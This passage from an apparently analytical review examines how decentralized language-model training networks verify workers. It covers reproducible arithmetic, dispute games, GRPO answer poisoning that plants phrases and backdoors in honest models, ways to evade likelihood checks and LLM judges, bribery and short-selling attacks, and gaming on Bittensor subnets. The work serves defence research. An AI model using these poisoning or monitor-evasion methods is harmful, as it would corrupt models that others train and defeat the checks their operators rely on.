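Other researchers have tried to work around the rounding. Arun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that computes at higher precision, rounds the result and records the borderline cases so that others can round them the same way. It slowed GPT-2 training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and produced 18 megabytes of records per step. The method fails if an error is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

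*TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each operator instead of requiring identical results. At the end of a dispute, the coordinator checks the result against a theoretical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using limits taken from real measurements, so the scheme again needs an honest majority. An attacker may also be able to stay within the limits at every operator, as forged training histories stayed within the tolerance in proof-of-learning.

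### Who pays for the challenge

Verde pays at least two workers to do every task. Many blockchain systems save money by paying one party and letting anyone challenge the result within a set period. Somebody then has to repeat the work without being asked, which raises the verifier's dilemma again. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that such a system depends on at least one honest validator who is paying attention and has enough reason to start a dispute.

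A reward for finding fraud may not reach the person who finds it. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* analyses systems that pay only the first successful challenger. A cheat who controls the order of challenges can sell the first place and use a second account to outbid everyone for it, because the money goes back to the cheat. The honest challenger then loses what it spent on checking.

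Paying every successful challenger an equal share works better, provided that each share covers the challenger's costs. If 20 challengers each spend 5 tokens, the reward pool must be at least 100. With a pool of 100, a cheat who deposited 200 tokens and controls 8 of the 20 challengers gets back 40 and loses 160. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the challengers work for the cheat. A cheat who could add accounts until there were 200 challengers would cut each honest challenger's share to half a token.

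A saboteur can cause trouble without winning any disputes. Suppose a training task costs 60 tokens to compute and a dispute makes the worker repeat 5% of it. Each false challenge then costs the worker about 3 tokens. A deposit from the challenger can cover this, and the prospect of losing it deters anyone who is after money. But a saboteur willing to lose 3,000 tokens can still start about 1,000 disputes.

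An attacker can use many false identities to submit false claims. If the referee settles the claims one at a time, the attacker can delay the result indefinitely. If it settles them all at once, the honest side may run out of money or computing power. Nehab and colleagues report that with BoLD, a dispute system for blockchains, the honest side must be able to put up at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose, compared with 51% for the system used by Optimism. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol that eases this problem by paying out the rewards from each round of disputes before the next, so that the honest side can use them as deposits.

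Nehab and colleagues' system, Dave, arranges claims in small groups, much like a tournament, so the honest side never has to dispute them all at once. With groups of eight, if the attacker can't keep honest moves off the blockchain, 16 false claims can delay a result by up to 16.7 days, and 65,536 can delay it by up to 24.9 days. If the attacker can block honest moves for a total of one week, these limits rise to 29.2 and 40.4 days. In both cases, making 4,096 times as many false claims adds only about 8 to 11 days to the maximum delay.

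Disputes can take weeks even when nobody blocks any moves, mainly because the rules have to allow for attackers who do. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports a widespread view among Ethereum users that nobody could block moves for more than seven days without the community stepping in, so dispute systems allow for about a week without a move. Waiting that long may be acceptable for a payment, but it's a serious problem for training because each step starts from the last one. The project either stops until the dispute ends or continues from a result it may later have to throw away. A coordinator on an ordinary server can set much shorter deadlines, but everyone then has to trust the server.

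### Correct work on hostile input

A worker can follow its instructions perfectly and still end up with a poisoned model if someone else has tampered with the data it learns from. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed this in shared reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on questions and learns from its successes.

In the method they studied, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

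advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 3 of 12 answers are right, the right ones score about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely. Workers can share this training easily because they need to exchange only the answers, which are short texts, and each worker then updates its own model.

The rule checks only the final result and the format, but the score applies to every word. The attackers exploited this by sending answers that earned the full reward but also contained something unwanted. The experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, and one of the four workers was malicious. Within 20 rounds, more than 60% of honest models' answers could contain the unwanted content. An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost 100% of answers after about 40 rounds, and a false equation, 2 + 2 = 5,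 levelled off at around 90%. An attack that made models import an outsider's code library succeeded a little over half the time, and another more than doubled the length of their answers.

When all workers answered the same questions, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. A smaller share did almost as much damage when each worker chose its own questions.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, each worker runs the answers it receives through its own copy of the model and rejects any that contain a word outside the 50 most likely at that point. This requires every worker to have the same model. In the second, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges the answers, and those it labels wrong or suspicious get no reward.

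| Unwanted content | Likelihood check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Stopped it | Let through 3.75% of poisoned answers |
| False equation | Caught about 20% | Let through 1.54% |
| Outside code library | Stopped it | Stopped it, according to the paper |
| Needlessly long answers | No effect | No effect |

Gensyn's companion article, *Hail to the Thief*, is less positive about code, reporting that the team did not use the judge successfully there. The judge was also strict with honest work, accepting only about 75% of good answers to the maths questions. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of them but let through 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to get around the defences, but Blagoev and colleagues expect that some could, for example by adding text that manipulates the judge.

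Checking the honest workers' updates with a proof or a dispute game would have found nothing wrong, because the workers computed them correctly from the answers they had received. Checking how the answers were produced would have been more useful. If all workers have the same model, publish their random seeds and use reproducible arithmetic such as RepOps, anyone can regenerate an answer and reject it if a single word differs. Blagoev and colleagues think this could be a perfect defence in that setting, but they didn't build it. The check isn't practical when workers train different models, since each worker would need a copy of everyone else's.

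The same gap appears when workers bring their own data. A hospital could commit to a set of falsely labelled scans, train on them exactly as instructed and supply a valid proof. If the coordinator chooses the data, workers can't attack this way, and the coordinator only has to make sure that its own data is clean. Projects that exist to learn from private data can't let the coordinator choose it, so they still need filters based on how an update changes the model.

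## When breaking the system pays

The deposit calculation for spot checks treated a saboteur's outside gain as a fixed sum, such as 1,000 tokens. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that attackers on an open network can create an outside gain by betting that the network will fail and then making it fail. An attacker who cares only about money may then act exactly like a saboteur. If so, a defence that stops only reward-seekers gives much less protection than it seems.

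### Betting against the network

The usual way to bet that a token's price will fall is a short sale. The attacker borrows tokens, sells them, waits for the price to fall, then buys the same number back and returns them. Someone who sells a million borrowed tokens at $1 each and buys them back at $0.60 makes $400,000, minus fees.

Ford and Böhme's argument has three premises:

1. Anyone can join the system under an anonymous identity. It may charge a modest entry fee. The police can't be relied on to find an attacker, who could be anywhere in the world.
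2. The system doesn't control most of the world's wealth. Outsiders can therefore raise as much money as the whole system is worth, at least for a while.
3. The system's security relies on participants avoiding some action, such as one that loses them money. That action would make the system visibly fail, or at least make failure noticeably more likely.

The attacker joins, behaves honestly until it has the reputation or stake it needs, and gradually builds a short position on an outside market. Then it takes the losing action. The attack can be profitable even if it usually fails. If it costs $30,000 in fees and lost deposits, has a 20% chance of success and earns $400,000 when it succeeds, the average profit is $50,000. Other traders can't price this risk correctly because only the attacker knows the attack is coming.

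If no losing action could harm the system, it would already be secure against Byzantine participants, and there would be no need to assume that everyone maximises their reward. Ford and Böhme conclude that rational and Byzantine participants are equivalent in a permissionless system, so the BAR model's distinction between them disappears.

This makes deposits much harder to set. With 5 checks in 100 stages, the deposit had to be about 19 times the saboteur's gain, so deterring a bet worth $400,000 would take a deposit of about $7.6 million. The attacker could respond by doubling the bet. Ford and Böhme describe their argument as a rough, informal sketch, and they don't calculate how large a bet a real market would accept, which largely determines whether a particular attack would pay.

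### Do training networks fit the premises?

Gauntlet fits the first premise because it is permissionless, but a project with a whitelist may not. Ford and Böhme exempt closed groups whose members know one another's identities and have signed contracts, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter them. They also exempt systems that verify identities so that the police can find offenders. Checking a machine's hardware and software, as Agora's Authorizer can, doesn't identify an offender unless the operator also knows who owns the machine.

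The second premise is easy to satisfy, because large technology companies and many states have far more money than a training network is likely to control. Whether the third holds depends on the defence. Incentive security explicitly assumes that nobody will cheat at a loss, and the game of coding assumes that attackers want the coordinator to accept their answers. A cryptographic proof of the computation makes no assumption about the worker's motives.

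The attacker also needs an asset to bet against. Gauntlet pays workers in tokens, but a project can pay in ordinary money instead. Li and Dahmani let clients in their training network pay in stablecoins, whose price is tied to an ordinary currency. An attacker can't profit by shorting stablecoins, but it might short the network's own token, which some participants have to lock up as stake.

Even if there is a token, the attacker needs somebody to lend it or to take the other side of the bet. The largest cryptocurrencies now have established markets for this. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) reports that outstanding futures contracts on the major crypto exchanges were worth about $24 billion for Bitcoin and $9.5 billion for Ether, Ethereum's currency, in April 2024. Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023) object in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* that Ford and Böhme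 rely on financial instruments that don't exist or aren't well established in cryptocurrency markets. That objection may still hold for a small training network's token, and a large short sale could push the token's price down before the attack begins. But Ford and Böhme expect these markets to develop as a system grows, so a network's success may make it a target.

A short seller profits only if other people learn of the failure. They would quickly notice if training stopped or the model produced nonsense, but they might overlook the small damage from the attacks that SENTINEL missed, or blame it on poor training settings. A backdoor is hidden by design, but an attacker could plant one, take out a short position and then publish the input that triggers it.

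Other attackers don't need a token or a public failure. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, lists the designers of a competing protocol and unfriendly states among a blockchain's possible attackers. A rival AI developer could gain by delaying a competing model, and a state might want to stop a model it can't control. Paying in dollars therefore removes only one source of outside gain.

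### Bribing other participants

Ford and Böhme recommend either checking identities or designing for Byzantine behaviour. However, Byzantine security usually holds only while the share of hostile participants stays below a limit, and an attacker with enough money may be able to exceed it.

Zhang and colleagues describe how to do this without owning any part of the network. The attacker sets up a smart contract on a different blockchain and puts a bribe fund into it. Participants who want a share commit to the contract and lock up a deposit. Under the contract, they follow the honest protocol until they control enough voting power, so they lose nothing by signing up. They must then attack, and the contract confiscates the deposit of anyone who backs out.

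Suppose ten validators have equal voting power, an attack needs more than half of them, and the fund holds 1,000 tokens. The first five to sign up carry on as usual. The attack begins when the sixth joins, and if it succeeds, each of the six receives 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues proved that honesty is a stable choice without the contract, but that with the contract, a validator who signs up never does worse than one who refuses. They assume that the attack pays participants more than honest work, and that the second blockchain is secure and can reliably determine what happened on the first.

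Owning the network's tokens may not stop participants from joining an attack, even though a successful attack would make their tokens worth less. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) shows why. Suppose each of 1,000 participants would lose 500 tokens' worth of value in a successful attack. Honest work pays 10 tokens, which become worthless if the attack succeeds, while the attacker offers a payment worth 11 whether or not it succeeds. Computing costs are the same for both choices, so the table leaves them out.

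| Choice | Payoff if the attack succeeds | Payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bribe | −489 | 11 |
| Refuse it | −500 | 10 |

Each participant does better by taking the bribe in both cases, as long as no single participant can decide the outcome. If they all take it, together they lose value worth 500,000 tokens and receive 11,000 tokens in bribes. In the Bitcoin attack that Leshno and colleagues analyse, the attacker also collects the ordinary rewards, which would reduce the attacker's net cost in this example to about 1,000 tokens.

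The same method could work on people who check training results. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, a briber would need to win over only three of the five verifiers.

### What it costs to outvote honest participants

Budish calculates how much a blockchain has to pay its honest participants to make a majority attack unprofitable. Let N be the amount of a resource, such as computing power, that they supply, c the cost of each unit per period, and p the total payment per period. If anyone can join, people keep joining until their costs use up the payment:

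N · c = p

To outvote them, an attacker must supply A times as much, where A is greater than 1, for t periods. If V is the value of a successful attack, it is unprofitable only if

A · N · c · t > V

Substituting p for N · c gives

p > V / (A · t)

Budish applies this to double-spending on Bitcoin, in which an attacker makes a payment and then replaces the part of the ledger that recorded it. In the main example, A is 1.43 and t is about 14 blocks, so each block's payment must be at least 5% of V. Securing Bitcoin against an attack worth $1 billion would therefore cost $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year at roughly one block every ten minutes. The actual payment has averaged about $250,000 per block in recent years, enough by this calculation to deter attacks worth up to $5 million.

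An attacker needs a far larger gain to make a profit if their equipment becomes worthless after the attack. Bitcoin miners, for example, use specialised chips that can do almost nothing else. Budish estimates that all of these chips together are worth about $12.5 billion, and an attacker who had to buy that much equipment would lose that amount if it became worthless.

Training networks mostly use ordinary graphics cards, which keep their value because other people can use them. Suppose a network pays its workers $10,000 an hour, and influence over the model depends on computing power. By Budish's first equation, the honest workers' costs also come to about $10,000 an hour. An attacker who can rent enough cards could outvote them for five hours at a cost of little more than $50,000, even if the model is worth millions. Deposits can raise this cost if the network can identify and confiscate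 the attacker's deposits in time.

### Whether attackers destroy their own stake

Li and Dahmani argue that attacking the ledger of their training network would often be economically irrational, because the attacker would destroy the value of its own tokens. The participants who maintain the ledger lock up tokens as a stake, and an attacker needs at least a third of the total stake to compromise it. Li and Dahmani cite evidence that major security incidents often cut a cryptocurrency's price by at least 25%, and that attacks on the protocol itself tend to cut it by more than 90%.

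According to a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, many protocols rely on this effect, known as token toxicity, and avoid slashing because it might punish honest mistakes. But a short seller profits from the same fall in price. If the attacker holds H tokens as stake, has sold S tokens short, and the price falls from P by a fraction d, its profit before other costs is

P · d · (S − H)

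Suppose participants have staked 30 million tokens worth $1 each. An attacker buys 10 million of them and sells 15 million short. If the price falls by 90%, the attacker loses $9 million on the stake and gains $13.5 million on the short sale, a profit of $4.5 million. Even if the network then confiscates the stake, now worth $1 million, the attacker makes $3.5 million. Li and Dahmani's argument is reasonable only if the market is too small for anyone to short more tokens than an attack requires.

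They do allow for outside gain among the validators who score the trained models. Honest scoring is a validator's best choice if

q · φ · s ≥ B + saved cost

where q is the chance of detection, φ the share of the stake that the network confiscates, s the stake and B the most that a validator can gain from outside. If the network catches half of all false scores and confiscates the whole stake, a validator who can gain up to 1,000 tokens and saves 4 in computing needs a stake of at least 2,008. The theorem takes B as given, so it offers no protection against a validator who finds a way to gain more.

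Attacks happen even when they supposedly make no economic sense. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, notes that Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum, suffered three majority attacks in August 2020. In the paper's model, attacking a system like Ethereum Classic is the best strategy when double-spending pays enough. The paper also shows that a blockchain can deter profit-driven attackers by making users wait longer before they treat a payment as final, since the attacker then has to replace more of the ledger. The necessary wait depends on the attacker's costs and its gain from a successful attack. That gain may be hard to estimate if it comes from a bet.

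### Punishing attackers without harming honest participants

A collapse in the token's price also hurts everyone who followed the rules. Slashing is meant to take money only from the attacker. Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it always achieves this when somebody makes honest participants accept conflicting versions of the ledger. They proved when such a protocol can exist:

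| Conditions | Can the protocol guarantee targeted punishment? |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time, but honest participants may go offline | Not if the attacker can hold half of the resources |
| Honest participants stay online, but messages may be delayed for an unknown time | Not if the attacker can hold a third |
| Honest participants stay online and messages arrive within a known time | Yes, if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake |

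Below the limits in the first two rows, suitable protocols can prevent conflicting versions altogether, so there is nothing to punish.

The proof for the first row uses two equal groups, one of which is hostile and pretends it never heard from the other. Each group builds its own version of the ledger, and the hostile group publishes its version later. Someone who arrives afterwards can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punished the hostile group would punish the honest one if the roles were reversed. In the second row, delays can hide the conflict until the attacker has sold its stake.

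The defence in the third row works because an attacker leaves evidence. Suppose there are 100 units of stake and every block needs signatures from 67 of them. If two conflicting blocks both get 67 signatures, at least 34 units must have signed both, which honest participants never do. An attacker with 66 units loses at least 34 as punishment, leaving it at most 32 against the honest participants' 34, who can then agree on a corrected ledger. With two-thirds of the stake or more, an attacker may be able to withdraw its money before the punishment takes effect.

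Budish and colleagues mention that attackers may profit from a short position, but they don't model these profits. Slashing makes an attack expensive, but a large enough short position could still cover the loss.

Their theorems also don't apply to attacks that only stop the ledger. An attacker with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can do this by staying silent. Because this looks the same as a network failure, Ethereum fines silent participants slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker an amount equal to 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting it for a week would cost 4.68%. A short seller might find that a cheap way to cause a visible failure.

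### A ledger that stops when in doubt

Leshno and colleagues designed an open protocol, Stubborn Nakamoto, that never lets honest participants accept conflicting records, however much money and computing power the attacker has. It modifies Bitcoin's protocol so that each computer waits before accepting a block as final. A computer stops if it detects a conflicting block that another honest computer might have accepted.

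Suppose messages take at most 10 seconds and the wait is 20 seconds. Ana's computer starts waiting at noon, and news of her block reaches Ben's computer within 10 seconds. Ben can accept a conflicting block only if his own wait ended before the news arrived, so he must have started more than 10 seconds before Ana. By the same reasoning, Ana can accept her block only if she started more than 10 seconds before Ben. Both can't be true, so at most one of the blocks becomes final.

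Leshno and colleagues define economic security as the lowest cost of making honest participants accept conflicting records. By this definition, their protocol has infinite security without relying on rewards or deposits, but messages must arrive within a known time, and a newcomer needs at least one honest participant who has stayed online. An attacker with enough computing power can still force the system to stop. The community then has to restart it from a new starting block that preserves all the final records. The attacker can repeat the attack but has to pay each time.

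This partly answers Ford and Böhme by showing that an open system can protect its records from any attacker, whatever the attacker's motive. But Ford and Böhme also count a shutdown as a failure, and someone who has bet against the token could still profit by causing one.

These results concern ledgers and don't show that a model was trained correctly. A ledger can be free of conflicts and still record that validators gave a poisoned update a high score. Slashing the poisoner also requires evidence. Two signatures on conflicting blocks prove that the signer broke the rules, but a harmful update contains no such proof. The coordinator therefore still has to check the training.

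### Griefing

Griefing means accepting a loss to make other people lose more. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* defines the griefing factor as the harm an attack does divided by its cost to the attacker. With a factor of 5, an attacker who spends 10 tokens makes the others lose 50.

A saboteur who can trigger slashing against honest workers can use it for griefing. Suppose ten workers do the same task, which pays each of them 10 tokens and costs each 4 to compute. Each has locked up a deposit of 40. If their answers conflict, the coordinator can't tell who lied, so it pays nobody and confiscates every deposit. One of them, a saboteur, sends a random number without computing anything and loses 40 tokens. Each of the nine honest workers loses 44 tokens and misses a profit of 6, so the harm is 9 × 50 = 450 tokens. The griefing factor, which is the harm to others divided by the attacker's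 loss, is 450 / 40, or about 11.

Doubling the deposit to 80 tokens barely helps. It doubles the saboteur's cost, but the harm also rises, to 810 tokens, so the factor is still about 10. A saboteur with a fixed budget can attack only half as often but does almost twice as much damage each time. Fines for missing a deadline create a similar problem, because a coordinator may not be able to tell whether a worker stayed silent or somebody blocked its messages.

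Griefing can be profitable. In Li and Dahmani's network, a successful challenger typically receives half of what the network confiscates from a validator. Honest validators are safe only if everyone who scores the same model gets exactly the same result, so Li and Dahmani fix details such as the numerical settings. If scores still varied slightly between graphics cards, an attacker could look for honest scores that the judges' machines wouldn't reproduce, challenge them, and collect 500 tokens each time a validator lost a stake of 1,000.

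An attacker may also accept losses now to profit later. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes attackers who reduce other validators' income until some of them leave. Suppose ten workers share 100 tokens a round, and an attacker controls two of them. If the attacker drives out five honest workers by making participation unprofitable, its share of the group rises from 20% to 40%, and its income can rise from 20 tokens to 40. If a sixth quits, it controls half of the remaining workers, enough to defeat a median or any other rule that needs an honest majority. The coordinator can't tell from the losses whether the attacker wants a larger income or control of the model.

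## What running training networks check

A live network has to run its checks in every round with the resources its operator has. In the Covenant-72B run, a round took about 21 minutes. At the upload speed of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed, a worker would need almost three hours to send a verifier one full copy of the weights. Spot checks that require sending whole checkpoints were therefore too slow, so the operators judged updates by their effect on the model instead.

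### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B was trained over Bittensor, a network in which computers compete to do AI work (Fortune, 2025). Bittensor is divided into separate markets called subnets, and it pays participants in newly issued tokens, known as emissions. Anyone could join the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, but Lidin and colleagues expected each worker to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs.

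Gauntlet's threat model includes deliberate poisoning, faults, and workers who accidentally damage the model while trying to raise their scores. Gauntlet deliberately lets workers vary their computation, for example by processing extra data or tuning their settings, and they earn more if the model improves. The validator therefore has no single correct update to compare theirs with.

Instead, it picks a few workers at random in each round and tests each one's update Δ on a random sample D of the training text:

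LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ is the current weights, and β is a step size smaller than the one used in training. An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497 scores 0.003, and one that raises the loss gets a negative score.

Lidin and colleagues found that these scores fluctuate between rounds even when a worker doesn't change its method. Within a single round, however, workers that had processed more data usually scored higher. The validator therefore passes only each round's ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which maintains a long-term rating for each worker.

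A copy of a good update would do well in this test. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own portion of the data, and the validator repeats the test on that portion. Honest training should help most on the text the worker trained on. The validator keeps a running value μ for each worker:

μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less. With γ at 0.9, a worker's μ of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a pass and falls to 0.35 after a failure. A copied update passes only about half the time, so μ drifts towards zero. The final score is μ multiplied by the rating, so the copier earns almost nothing. The same test works against someone who sends one update from several accounts. It may be weaker in Covenant-72B, where the assigned portions of data could overlap and a worker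 might copy from another with similar data.

Checks that need less compute cover more workers per round. They test for missing, late or wrongly formatted updates and for workers whose copy of the model has fallen behind. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

Covenant-72B limits oversized updates by scaling each update relative to the median length. In the earlier example of nine updates of 0.2 and one of −100, scaling turns the −100 into −0.2. The average becomes 0.16 instead of −9.82, so the saboteur slows the training a little but can't reverse it.

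A worker that fails these tests loses pay and its place in the average, which includes only the top scorers and weights them equally. Gauntlet's first run had 15 places and Covenant-72B had up to 20. Pay depends on the square of the gap between a worker's score and the lowest score, to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many accounts. Someone with ten graphics cards earns more from one account than from ten if pooling the cards raises that gap more than 3.2-fold, since 3.2² is about 10. A saboteur has the opposite incentive, because each extra account among the top scorers brings more influence over the model.

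Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour and that a worker with a good record can send a single bad update before its score falls. In the first run, the validator could test only five workers per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each average were included on the basis of their workers' earlier scores. A backdoor could pass even when the validator tests the update.

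### What happened in the Gauntlet runs

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds and paid strangers in real tokens. The model scored about as well as one the researchers trained conventionally. They also simulated a worker with twice the usual data, whose rating rose, and one three rounds behind, whose rating fell. Neither was hostile. Lidin and colleagues say that scaling the updates greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine workers in practice. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory, but they give no figure for the reduction.

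In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 workers sent updates in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. At least 70 different workers contributed over the whole run. The other 7.5 updates per round include suspected copies, poor work and updates left out only because a round could use at most 20, so the figure isn't a count of attackers.

The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, got 65.6%. Nobody ruined the run, but it is unclear how hard anyone tried. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026, so a saboteur may have had little to gain from sabotaging it.

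Gauntlet also relies on a participant that workers can't check. Several validators, each with a stake, score the workers, but the one with the largest stake supplies the official copy of the model and the list of top scorers. Whoever controls that validator can decide whose updates count. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of data from the network's active subnets, reports that in many of them 1–2% of participants could together control a majority of the stake.

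### INTELLECT-2 keeps strangers away from the weights

The company Prime Intellect avoided most of these problems by having outsiders' computers generate answers to maths and coding questions, while its own cluster computed every change to the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used this setup to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using GRPO, the method that Blagoev and colleagues attacked. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training, so outsiders could still do most of the work.

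Anyone could join Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run, and a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer cards was enough, according to its launch announcement. The worker software checked the machine's hardware and connection, registered the machine on a ledger and waited for a central server to invite it.

The checks mostly assume an attacker who wants to save effort:

| What the worker might do | How validators check |
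|---|---|
| Run a smaller, altered or less precise model | They compare its activations with their own (TOPLOC) |
| Stop answers early | The answer must reach the maximum length or end with a marker that the model gave a probability above 10% |
| Write with a small model, then run the large one over the text | They look for too many words that the large model finds improbable |
| Choose easy problems | The worker's address, the training step and its number of submissions determine the problems |
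| Send a file that crashes the trainer | They test the file's format |

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the worker records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. TOPLOC uses the largest because rounding affects them least. The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the worker's record. It can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one, so checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating the answer.

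The comparison allows small differences. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, up to 38 of the 128 values may differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. Where the exponents match, the remaining digits must be close on average.

The worker compresses its record into the coefficients of a polynomial. In a simplified example, the two largest activations are 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3. Both points lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the worker sends only the coefficients 2 and 3. The validator finds the positions of its own largest activations and checks whether the line gives matching values there. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations.

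In laboratory tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when worker and validator used different graphics cards. During the INTELLECT-2 run, it slowed workers by about 1%. Validators checked a random subset of submissions, usually within a minute. If they rejected a submission, the network slashed the worker and evicted it.

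TOPLOC shows that the worker ran the right model over a text, but not that the model wrote it. A saboteur could write a poisoned answer by hand, run the model over it and send a valid record. The test for improbable words measures the overall pattern, so it might miss one short phrase in an answer thousands of tokens long. Blagoev and colleagues' likelihood check, which rejects an answer for a single improbable word, would be stricter. Setting the problems in advance does help, because their false-equation attack needed an attacker who could choose which questions to answer.

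The workers also calculated the rewards, and the check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe requires only that each reward falls within set bounds. A saboteur could therefore mark a wrong answer as right unless somebody scored it again.

The experiments ran for two weeks on outside machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, most by pseudonym. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8. The researchers don't report how many workers they caught cheating, so the experiments show that the checks were practical to run but provide little evidence of how well they worked against determined attackers.

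### FLock and the 68% figure

*Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for fine-tuning language models in which workers and validators both lock up tokens. Validators score the updates, and the network confiscates tokens from workers whose contributions are malicious or poor. The abstract reports a 68% reduction in the success of adversarial attacks.

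This figure measures resistance to an attack made after training, in which a user adds a specially constructed string of characters to a harmful request to get the model to comply. It doesn't measure protection against malicious workers. The attack succeeded 38.3% of the time on the original model and 12.1% of the time on the best of the jointly trained ones, a reduction of 68%. For two of the eight versions, the rate was 19.5%, a reduction of 49%.

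In a separate experiment, one of eight workers tried to plant a backdoor during 200 rounds of training. With three ordinary training methods, the backdoor was working nearly 90% of the time within 40 rounds. With FLock it almost never worked, and the model's general performance kept improving.

The experiment simulated eight government agencies as workers on a single cluster, and the three methods used for comparison had no defence against poisoning. Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with rejecting the bad updates. But the attacker designed the backdoor to leave general test scores intact, so validators can catch it only if their tests measure more than general performance. The experiment doesn't show whether strangers paid to validate would run such tests.

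FLock's payment rule could also discourage validators from reporting what they find. The network averages their scores, weighted by stake, and pays validators more the closer they are to that average. Suppose a dishonest validator with 60 tokens gives a poisoned update 0.9, while two honest ones with 20 tokens each give it 0.1. The average is 0.58. The dishonest validator is 0.32 away and the honest ones are 0.48 away, so the dishonest one earns more for being closer, and its larger stake can raise its share further.

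### Trusted parts and untested defences

Each of these systems is open in some places and closed in others. The closed parts stop attacks that the checks themselves would miss.

| System | Who took part | What participants had to trust | Whom this keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Strangers | The validator with the most stake | Workers who would vote for their own updates |
| Covenant-72B | Strangers | A dataset chosen by the organisers | Workers who would bring poisoned text |
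| INTELLECT-2 | Strangers | The company's training cluster | Anyone who would send false weight updates |
| INTELLECT-2 | Strangers | The company's validators | Lazy or bribed verifiers |
| FLock experiment | Simulated agencies | Validators with most of the stake | A minority of dishonest validators |

Strangers had a chance to attack Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2, but neither run included planned attacks with a known number of attackers. Laboratory tests, such as those of FLock, SENTINEL and Verde, include only attacks that the researchers chose. Some defences have had neither kind of test. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a training network with slashing and a rule that makes participants commit to answers before revealing them. Its developers tested the code but acknowledge that it hasn't yet faced hostile participants on a public network.

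### Gaming and disputes on Bittensor

Bittensor has recently had several problems that checking updates wouldn't catch. Subnet 9 originally had each worker train a whole model and gave the entire reward to the worker with the best one. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged workers to hoard their models. The work was genuine, but sharing an improvement would have helped a rival win. The researchers redesigned the subnet so that workers train one model together and each earns a share of the reward.

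Subnet owners can also exploit the reward rules. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* explains that a subnet can attract more emissions if more money flows into its token than out of it. Workers who sell their pay create an outflow, so an owner can benefit by destroying, or "burning", that pay instead. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets FalconX counted were burning at least 99% of it. Workers there may have been contributing for nothing, and it is unclear who, if anyone, was paying them. TAO Daily's *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets* describes a rule change aimed at a related practice, in which failing subnets collect emissions while they wind down. When a subnet closes, the network now takes back the tokens it bought with its own emissions, but only those bought after the change.

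ORO's *How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* warns that validators can collude with workers, and that every competitor knows a test problem once the network has used it. Gauntlet is less exposed to leaked problems because it draws fresh samples from a huge dataset, but it can't rule out collusion.

Crucible Labs proposes that a subnet owner who confirms an exploit should announce it and pause registration. The network would then withhold emissions from everyone on the subnet, so nobody could profit from the exploit. This deters attackers who want money, but a saboteur could use it to stop every honest worker's pay with a single confirmed exploit.

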